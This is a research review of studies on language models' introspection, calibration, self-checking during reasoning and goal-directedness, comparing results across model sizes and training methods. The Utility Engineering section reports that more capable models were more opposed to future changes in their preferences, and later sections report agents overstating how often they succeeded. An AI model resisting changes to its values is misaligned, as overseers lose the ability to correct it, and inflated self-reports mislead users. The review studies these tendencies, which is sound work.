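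Size seems to matter more when a model has no direct training in self-report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights to choose products for invented characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much a washing machine's noise mattered compared with its price. The models learned these only from examples of choices, and the researchers later asked them to state the preferences as numbers. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the 32B model began to describe the preferences accurately.

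Even that model learned to describe its preferences accurately only late in training. Early in a separate training run, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences it was meant to learn, but only 0.25 with its descriptions. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences had moved to earlier layers, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this let the network's existing mechanisms for putting information into words use them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14B model, it described its preferences much better than when they trained all of them. So part of the difficulty that had seemed due to model size was due to where training had stored the information.

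Anthropic has found a related division in Claude, where a small set of representations called the J-space supports flexible reasoning. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital or the currency. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The paper on this work, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares the J-space to the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words. If the comparison holds, a larger model could do much more internal processing without being able to report much more of it.

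Newer open models don't simply improve with each generation either. Fornasiere and colleagues found that both Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B could pick out the disturbed sentence. Qwen3.8-27B could also tell dropout from noise without any examples, and it got better as the disturbance grew stronger. Gemma4-31B could not do this reliably, and it was worse than most of the other models at saying whether a single sentence had been disturbed. The two models are similar in size, so something else about their design or training must account for the difference.

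OLMo's base model is the most favourable evidence for the claim that scaled-up transformers become agents through self-monitoring. Training on prediction alone was enough for it to use information about its own processing in an answer, and a larger base model might do this with less prompting and for more kinds of state. But it had learned to locate an artificial disturbance, which is much less than judging its own reasoning and changing its approach. The models that Macar and colleagues studied came to report injected concepts reliably with preference training, and a 7B model learned to do so after training on 40 concepts. If detecting one's own states did lead to agency, developers could start small models on that path without scaling them up.

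## Whether self-assessment improves with scale and with training to reason

For a model that learns or reasons by itself, recognizing its own wrong answers matters more than locating an artificial disturbance. If scaled-up transformers will become agents through self-monitoring, this ability to recognize errors should improve with size, and might also improve with reinforcement learning on hard problems, where catching a mistake can earn a reward.

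### Early results on base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four base models from Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion weights. A model answered a question on a topic such as trivia, arithmetic or programming. The researchers then put its answer into a new prompt and asked the model whether it was true or false. They took the probability the model assigned to "true", which they called P(True), as its assessment of its own answer.

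Larger models assessed their answers better in almost all cases. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. This happened even though the task was harder for larger models, because each model assessed its own answers, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a small model.

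The ability depended on the prompt. Without examples of the task, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the models separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped on questions with short answers.

P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, may not measure self-monitoring. Kadavath and colleagues point out that an answer's truth is a fact about the world, and that the model has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote the answer. A larger model may judge answers better simply because it knows more about history and arithmetic.

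They therefore also trained the models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability of knowing the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". The target for each question was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled from the model. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming |
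|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over unevenly to other subjects, and did so better in larger models. But the model could have learned which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it could answer itself. A further test compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each predicted its own performance somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small. The skill may therefore have been mostly judging difficulty, with a little self-knowledge.

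This is still some of the better evidence that pre-training at scale helps a model assess itself. The P(True) results came from base models that had no training in self-assessment. A version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but making its probabilities less extreme largely fixed this, so post-training had apparently distorted the model's confidence without removing the information in it.

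### Evidence on size since 2022

In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found that larger models usually do better on measures of metacognition. But there are few data points, and most come either from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from large proprietary models of undisclosed size. Researchers have also tended to test the two groups on different tasks, so comparing them mixes the effect of size with the effects of training, prompts and subject matter.

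The survey describes a study in which GPT-5 could report how heavily it weighed different factors in a decision roughly as well as people can, whereas GPT-4o could not. The later model did better, but OpenAI has not published either model's size, and it changed much more than size between them.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models through their behavior rather than by asking them about themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to answer as many questions correctly as possible. The model first sees how well the teammate did on earlier questions. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, and so could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had gotten wrong.

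A model could succeed at this by recognising questions that look difficult, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. The remaining correlation between a model's choices and whether it could answer the questions never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Whether the model could answer therefore explained at most about 9% of the remaining variation in its choices. When Ackerman replaced right and wrong with a finer measure, how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers, the correlation for the best model was nearly 0.5.

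Newer models generally did better, but most could not use what they knew about themselves to improve the result. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate who was always right, and OpenAI's models were nearly always too inclined to answer rather than delegate. Several models also delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were relatively good at these.

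Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to give a different one. It can do this reliably only if it can work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this test with how often they did when told only that the earlier answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

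GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose success on both sets of multiple-choice questions could not be due to a simpler strategy, such as guessing at random. Several larger models from other companies did not pass all the checks, so size can't be the whole explanation. Ackerman suspects that OpenAI's post-training contributed.

Models of similar size can differ by a factor of two in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. Cacioli compared four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using the probabilities of their answer tokens as a measure of confidence. On trivia questions, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer from the base version of Llama-3-8B was right, but only 15% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma was the most accurate of the four models and base Llama the least. On a second set of questions, confidence was most informative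 for the post-trained version of Llama, and how informative it was did not correlate with accuracy.

Because of this difference, the post-trained Llama would be more accurate than Gemma if each gave only the half of its answers that it was most confident in. Llama would then be right 82.8% of the time and Gemma 80.1%, although across all the trivia questions Llama got 58.4% right and Gemma got 62.7%.

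However, the rankings are sensitive to scoring errors. Mistral-7B fell from first place to third on the trivia questions when Cacioli corrected the automatic scorer, which had marked many right answers wrong. Even after the correction, 18.4% of the answers the scorer rejects are right.

### Three families of models

A better way to study size is to compare models from the same developer. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* did this with 20 models and 524 questions on subjects including learning, attention and social reasoning. The table gives the withdraw delta (the percentage of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the percentage of right answers it withdrew) for three families. Cacioli, who designed the battery, used the calibration task to study scaling.

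| Models, from smallest to largest | Calibration task | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, mini and full | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 | 5.1, 23.0, 27.9 |
| Qwen 80B, 235B and 480B | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 | 29.5, 23.1, 31.2 |
| Gemma 1B, 12B and 27B | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 | 27B scored lower than 12B: 10.9 against 21.0 |

Cacioli concludes that no single law relates size to this kind of metacognition. The GPT-5.4 results support the idea that larger models assess themselves better, but the Gemma results don't. In the Qwen family, self-assessment gets steadily worse with size on the calibration task, but the largest model does best on average. That model also specialises in programming, so it differs from the others in more than size.

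The differences may also be partly due to chance. The calibration task has only 90 questions, and each model answered them once. If a model got 20 of them wrong, withdrawing one more of those answers would raise its score by 5 points, about the difference between neighbouring versions of GPT-5.4.

The battery paper's claim that accuracy and self-assessment are "largely inverted" across models is even weaker. The paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two, which suggests they are nearly unrelated. It also cites the inverse ranking from Cacioli's other study as independent support, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that result.

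Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average withdraw delta, yet it answered 98.6% of the questions directly in the task that let models ask for a hint or decline. The paper describes this as monitoring without regulation. But an answer with a hint earned only half credit, so a model with more than a 50% chance of being right should answer directly. Sonnet scored 0.910 out of 1 on this task, which suggests it rarely needed a hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints more often and scored 0.803.

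### The choice of confidence scale

In much of the research on self-assessment, models state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that models use very little of this scale. For each of six models, the three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

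Dai and Wang then asked the same questions with different rating scales. All seven models in this part of the study had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one. The improvement ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models did much worse because they kept giving numbers near the top. Some models also gave ratings outside the scale when it was unusual. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, the smaller of two Qwen3 models gave a rating well outside the range 21.2% of the time.

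On the usual scale, larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. The M-ratio was 0.78 for the Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and 0.62 for the one with 30 billion. For Llama 4, it was 0.82 for the larger model and 0.76 for the smaller. But with the scale from 60 to 100, the larger Qwen3 model scored only 0.55. The wording of the question can therefore change the M-ratio as much as an eightfold difference in size, so it is hard to judge the effect of size by comparing studies that used different scales.

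The M-ratios are also doubtful. Dai and Wang calculate the ratio's numerator and denominator from the same data on confidence and correctness, the procedure Cacioli abandoned. Servajean and Servajean note that other researchers have questioned whether even a correctly calculated M-ratio is independent of task performance. The larger model in each family also has the higher AUROC, at 0.82 against 0.74 for Qwen3 and 0.84 against 0.80 for Llama 4, but AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, and the larger models were also more accurate.

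### Declining to answer

By late 2026, leading models differed enormously in how often they guessed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, on which a model can decline to answer. One of its measures is

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of questions it answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

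A model's guess rate depends both on how well it can separate questions it can answer correctly from those it can't and on how confident it has to be before it answers. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero without any ability to assess itself. The guess rates therefore don't show that Gemini 4 Argon is more than ten times as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at recognizing its own limits.

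Suppose a model would get 50 out of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 1.5. Its developer could produce very different results by changing only how confident the model must be to answer.

| Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 26 | 27 | 49% |
| High | 24 | 3 | 73 | 4% |

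The cautious version makes far fewer mistakes but also withholds about half of the right answers that the bolder version gives. To compare the self-knowledge of real models, we would need to know how many right answers each lost by guessing less.

The models also ran at different effort settings, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum, which allows the longest reasoning, and Gemini 4 Carbon at high. If longer reasoning makes a model more likely to commit to an answer, the settings could explain part of the difference.

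The low rates for Google's models contrast with the results for four earlier Gemini models in the battery, which kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a change in how Google trains its models to abstain would explain the contrast more easily than size alone. A model that keeps every answer may have no information about its errors, or it may have that information but not have learned to use it.

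### Whether reinforcement learning teaches self-checking

Models rarely questioned their own work before developers trained them specifically to reason. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that under standard prompts, models acknowledged an error in fewer than 0.5% of their solutions to a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning models, by contrast, often write that they should check a result or try another approach. *Meta-R1* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute this to reinforcement learning.

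It is easy to see why reinforcement learning might have this effect. If a model's first answer is right with probability *p*, and checking corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *b* of its right ones, then

final accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c* − *pb*

Suppose checking corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Checking would then raise accuracy from 60% to 62% in a weaker model, but lower it from 90% to 83% in a stronger one. Training that rewards right answers should therefore favour checks that distinguish errors from correct answers, and a more accurate model should need stronger evidence of an error before it changes an answer.

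Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that checking its own work can help a model improve through reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they applied the same reinforcement learning to two small models, a Qwen model and a Llama model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. Before this training, it already tended to verify its results and backtrack from dead ends, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers.

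The model that checked its work learned more from the same training, which is close to what we would expect if learning to learn required self-monitoring. But this shows only that checking helps, not that learning requires it. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing habit of checking more than it created one. In Countdown, a model can check its work by comparing a number with the target in the prompt, which requires information about the puzzle but none about how the model's own reasoning is going.

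*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how much reflection achieves once a model has an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion weights. Another language model marked each place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 94% of its choices. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

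More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas a system that monitored its chance of error should reflect more on the hard ones.

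The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were presumably already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means that reflection corrected a net 15% of its errors, which is modest but not negligible.

Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They took correct solutions in which the answer came up at least seven times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better correction for only 0.3, so higher scores after training on longer solutions don't show that models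 have learned to catch their mistakes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues treat corrections made before the model's first full answer as ordinary reasoning. That would include most backtracking from dead ends in Countdown. Reasoning models could therefore do a lot of useful checking before their first full answer and have little left to correct afterward.

### Whether reasoning weakens self-assessment

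Some evidence suggests that training to reason makes models worse at assessing their finished answers. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that long reasoning improved performance but reduced metacognitive sensitivity, according to Liu and colleagues. Training small models on the reasoning of large ones also lowered the small models' sensitivity. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model had higher sensitivity than the larger ones. Sha and colleagues think that longer series of steps are harder for a model to evaluate. But they tested only tasks that involve manipulating digits, so the result may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

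Another possible explanation is that the model corrects the errors it detects before it reports its confidence, which would make the result weaker evidence against the idea that reasoning involves self-monitoring. Suppose a model makes 40 errors and can detect 30 of them. If it reports its confidence immediately, it can give those 30 answers a low rating, and its sensitivity will look good. If it first uses the same ability to correct the 30 errors, the 10 that remain are the ones it can't detect. Its confidence will then fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, even though it monitored itself just as well.

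Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring a model's confidence at several points in its reasoning. If good monitoring repaired the errors, confidence should fall just before the model corrects itself. If long reasoning made self-assessment harder, confidence should become less informative even where the model makes no corrections.

Comparisons between related models in the battery also show that training to reason doesn't reliably improve self-assessment. The ordinary version of Qwen 80B had an average withdraw delta of 29.5 points, while the reasoning version was more accurate but had a delta of only 1.5 and kept nearly all its answers. By contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 kept 97.8% of its answers on the calibration task, while the reasoning model R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on every task, including four on which it had answered everything correctly. In both families,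 the reasoning model's choices did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Ackerman likewise found that models seemed to do worse at the Delegate Game in thinking mode. They tended to put almost all their probability on one answer by the end, which left little variation in confidence to measure. Ackerman cautions that a model may still have had a useful signal before it settled on the answer.

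Other studies suggest that reasoning models have information that they don't use. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes work in which DeepSeek-R1 could not report the length of its own reasoning, while smaller models trained on R1's output carried reliable information about how far through their reasoning they were. Herd (2026) reports in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* that some reasoning models, when given unanswerable questions, expressed doubt while reasoning and then answered confidently. In such cases, models seem to monitor their reasoning without using what they detect to control their answers.

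Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but their ability to judge a finished answer has improved less consistently and has sometimes declined. These results make it hard to argue that better reasoning requires better self-assessment in general. It is still reasonable to argue that learning to learn requires self-monitoring during the reasoning, but most tests of confidence measure only how well a model assesses its finished answer.

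### The incentive to close the gap

Herd expects the gap between human and machine self-assessment to shrink soon. In Herd's view, metacognitive skills are a large part of what language models still lack, because these skills are hard to learn from text. Writers usually publish their conclusions and some of their reasoning, but seldom describe how they decided what to think about next or when to double-check.

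*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), which Herd draws on, compared the written reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The people spent much more time thinking about their own thinking than the models did. The models often checked claims they had already verified, and on less structured problems they narrowed their range of strategies when they needed to broaden it. They were capable of many useful behaviours but didn't use them when doing so would have helped.

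This is why Herd thinks there are easy improvements to make. Developers have a strong commercial reason to teach a model to notice when an approach is failing, because it could then give better answers with less computation. Herd reports that researchers can already train simple classifiers to estimate from a model's activations whether it is likely to be right, and have used them to cut short unnecessary reasoning. The model itself still has to be taught to use this information.

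Some evidence suggests that training models directly on self-assessment improves it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a question and, separately, whether they knew the answer. One model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the question began by asking whether it knew. After being trained to make the two responses agree, it gave the right answer both times. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning that rewards a model for assessing its own performance accurately, which made the doubt it expressed match its internal uncertainty more closely.

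However, developers also have an incentive to make models guess. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a guess with any chance of success is worth more than declining. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above

*k* / (1 + *k*)

This threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and zero with no penalty. A company that trains its models to do well on tests without penalties therefore trains them to answer even when their confidence is low. This incentive could explain the high guess rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though the rates alone don't show that it influenced their training.

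Herd's prediction could still be right, since users have good reasons to want a model that signals when it can't answer reliably. But if developers close the gap by training directly for self-assessment, better self-assessment in future models will be weak evidence that scaling produces it. Developers tend to use their newest training methods on their largest models, so size and self-assessment could rise together even if the increase in size contributed nothing.

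## Whether self-monitoring and agency rise together

If self-monitoring leads to agency, models that monitor themselves better should also tend to pursue goals more. Testing this requires a measure of agency to compare with measures of self-assessment. Researchers have proposed several, and whether larger models appear more agentic depends on which one is used.

### Measures of agency

Success at a task is a poor measure by itself, because a model can fail through lack of ability or through not using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

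goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it gains 1.5 cm over random choices when it could have gained 2 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as tall a tower as its measuring ability allows.

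Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in a text-based world with three to five blocks. Measurements of a block's height were noisy, so it helped to take several. The researchers first had each model estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured every block that well. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant text added.

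Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. It seems to have monitored its work without acting on what it noticed.

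The models ranked similarly across the tasks, but their goal-directedness had little to do with their ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, yet no better than other models at a larger task that included building one. The study, from early 2025, left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. It also covers only goals that the prompt assigns, so it can't show whether a model has goals of its own.

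Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that nobody had assigned to models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model has incoherent preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The rate of these cycles fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest.

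The researchers also fitted a value to each outcome, using

*P*(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These values predicted the choices of more capable models better. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest picked the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences.

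Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge with scale, but consistent preferences don't show that a model would act on them. Each choice between A and B takes a single token and has no consequences for the model. Human writing is also fairly consistent about which outcomes are good, so a better predictor of text could give more coherent answers without wanting anything. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models come to have similar preferences because their pre-training data overlaps.

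Longer tasks give a less orderly picture. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model always picks the same wrong option. Variance is the part that comes from answers differing between attempts. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would make mostly consistent errors.

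Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

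As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

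But error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while a model gets steadier. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. Error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though variance halves and total error falls by three quarters. The result describes the failures that remain, and is weak evidence about how steadily larger models pursue a goal when they succeed.

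*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choosing between two described outcomes is a short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that coherence on easy questions rises with model size. The papers disagree about whether this coherence carries over to long tasks, where agency matters most, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't test those. Everitt and colleagues' results indicate that a model may also be able to do a long task well but not try very hard.

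*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may keep failing because it lacks ability, whatever its goal. The researchers varied an agent's environment and searched the agent's activations for information about the goal. The agent performed well after changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

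### A study of both properties

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested the same models for agency and self-monitoring. Their criterion comes from a list of possible indicators of consciousness, though they don't claim that the models are conscious. It requires an agent whose beliefs guide its actions and change in response to self-monitoring.

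The researchers wrote prompts that contradicted a model's knowledge. For example, they might state that, according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, New York is the capital of France, then ask for the capital. They treat the model's internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs, and its final answer as an action.

To measure the strength of a belief, they took the activations from one layer at one point in the model's reasoning. They inserted these into a separate prompt, in place of the "x" in a sentence offering to explain what x is, and let the model continue. If any of several such continuations mentioned Paris, the activations scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. Belief dominance is the average of these scores:

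BD(Paris) = activations that yield "Paris" / activations tested

If 60 of 100 sets of activations yield Paris and 20 yield New York, Paris leads by 0.40.

The lead changed with the source of the claim. In Gemma-3 27B, New York's median lead was 0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and 0.40 when it came from the encyclopaedia. In Llama-3.3 70B, Paris stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.27 to 0.20. The belief dominant during the reasoning also tended to match the final answer.

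Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then amplified the answer that a model had not chosen by adding activations that represented it. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they amplified, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the model still gave its original answer, so the intervention changed the answer less often than these percentages suggest. They report that it could change the answer even when the written reasoning was held fixed.

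This is good evidence that the representations help cause the answers, but that is a very weak kind of agency. A program that predicts coin flips from two counts would seem to have it too, since its counts change with its observations and changing a count changes its prediction. Neither the program nor a model that answers "Paris" has to estimate how its answer will affect the world, or have a goal that lasts beyond that answer. The researchers also start by viewing language models as agents, so their experiments test how the models choose answers, not whether choosing an answer makes something an agent.

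To test monitoring, the researchers sorted questions by whether a belief's dominance had been low, medium or high, and gave each model 30 labelled examples. The model then had to label new questions without answering them. Gemma and Llama were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Singh and colleagues showed that the model in an earlier experiment of this kind could have learned the labels from the text alone. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran two checks that partly answer this objection. On questions where Gemma's and Llama's labels differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's. When the researchers injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text, the share of questions that Gemma labelled "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect.

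So the labels depended on the model's internal state. But an injected "New York" may affect the later layers in much the same way as a prompt that mentioned New York more prominently. The model could then choose a higher label because it was representing New York, without registering that it was doing so. The researchers accept that only further work on the mechanism could confirm that the models have a separate monitoring process.

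They also tested for control. When they told Llama to defer to the user, it adopted the false suggestion in 39% of cases when the two beliefs conflicted little and 53% when they conflicted strongly. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, the rate fell from 11% under low conflict to 7% under high conflict. These results are consistent with Llama detecting the conflict and relying more on its instructions as a result. However, the conflict score depends on how strongly the model represents each answer, and these strengths may explain some of the pattern.

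Even if the models do monitor themselves, the study shows only that self-monitoring and a thin form of agency can occur together. It doesn't test whether models with more of one have more of the other. Qwen3-4B gave similar results on beliefs and answers, so this kind of agency doesn't seem to need a large model.

### Longer tasks and unreliable self-assessment

Agents have become far better at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months, or eightfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added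 much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

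A model with a long horizon keeps working towards an outcome over many actions, which is closer to agency in the fuller sense than answering a question is. But METR chooses the outcome, and a horizon measures ability as well as persistence. Progress is also uneven. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

Self-assessment doesn't show the same steady rise. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, but this ability rose with general capability only among Claude models.

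In a second experiment, each model received offers of nine programming contracts, one at a time. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve, and accepted only those, would average 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt.

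Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn much more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned about nothing, even though its prompt included its repeated failures.

Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. If a model estimates that it has a 70% chance of success, its expected gain from a contract is 40 cents, so it should accept. If its real chance is 50%, it gains nothing on average. The models therefore pursued the assigned goal sensibly but misjudged their own chances of success. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can show agency without accurate self-monitoring, at least over a short series of decisions.

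The third experiment used 499 longer tasks in which an agent had to fix real software problems. After each action, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned about the task. GPT-4o, the weakest model, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

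Agents also misjudge work they have finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent predicted it had succeeded in 77% of tasks when it had succeeded in 22%. Prompting agents to look for bugs in their work usually gave the best-calibrated estimates, so some of their misjudgment came from how they reviewed it.

*Blind Spots* (2026), which tested how well models predict their own success on command-line tasks, seems to support a link between agency and self-assessment. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, compared with 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. But a model's overestimate can shrink because it succeeds more often, even if its self-assessment doesn't improve. A model that always predicts 80% is overconfident by 40 points if it succeeds 40% of the time, but by only 15 if it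 succeeds 65% of the time.

An agent's reports can also understate what it has detected. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

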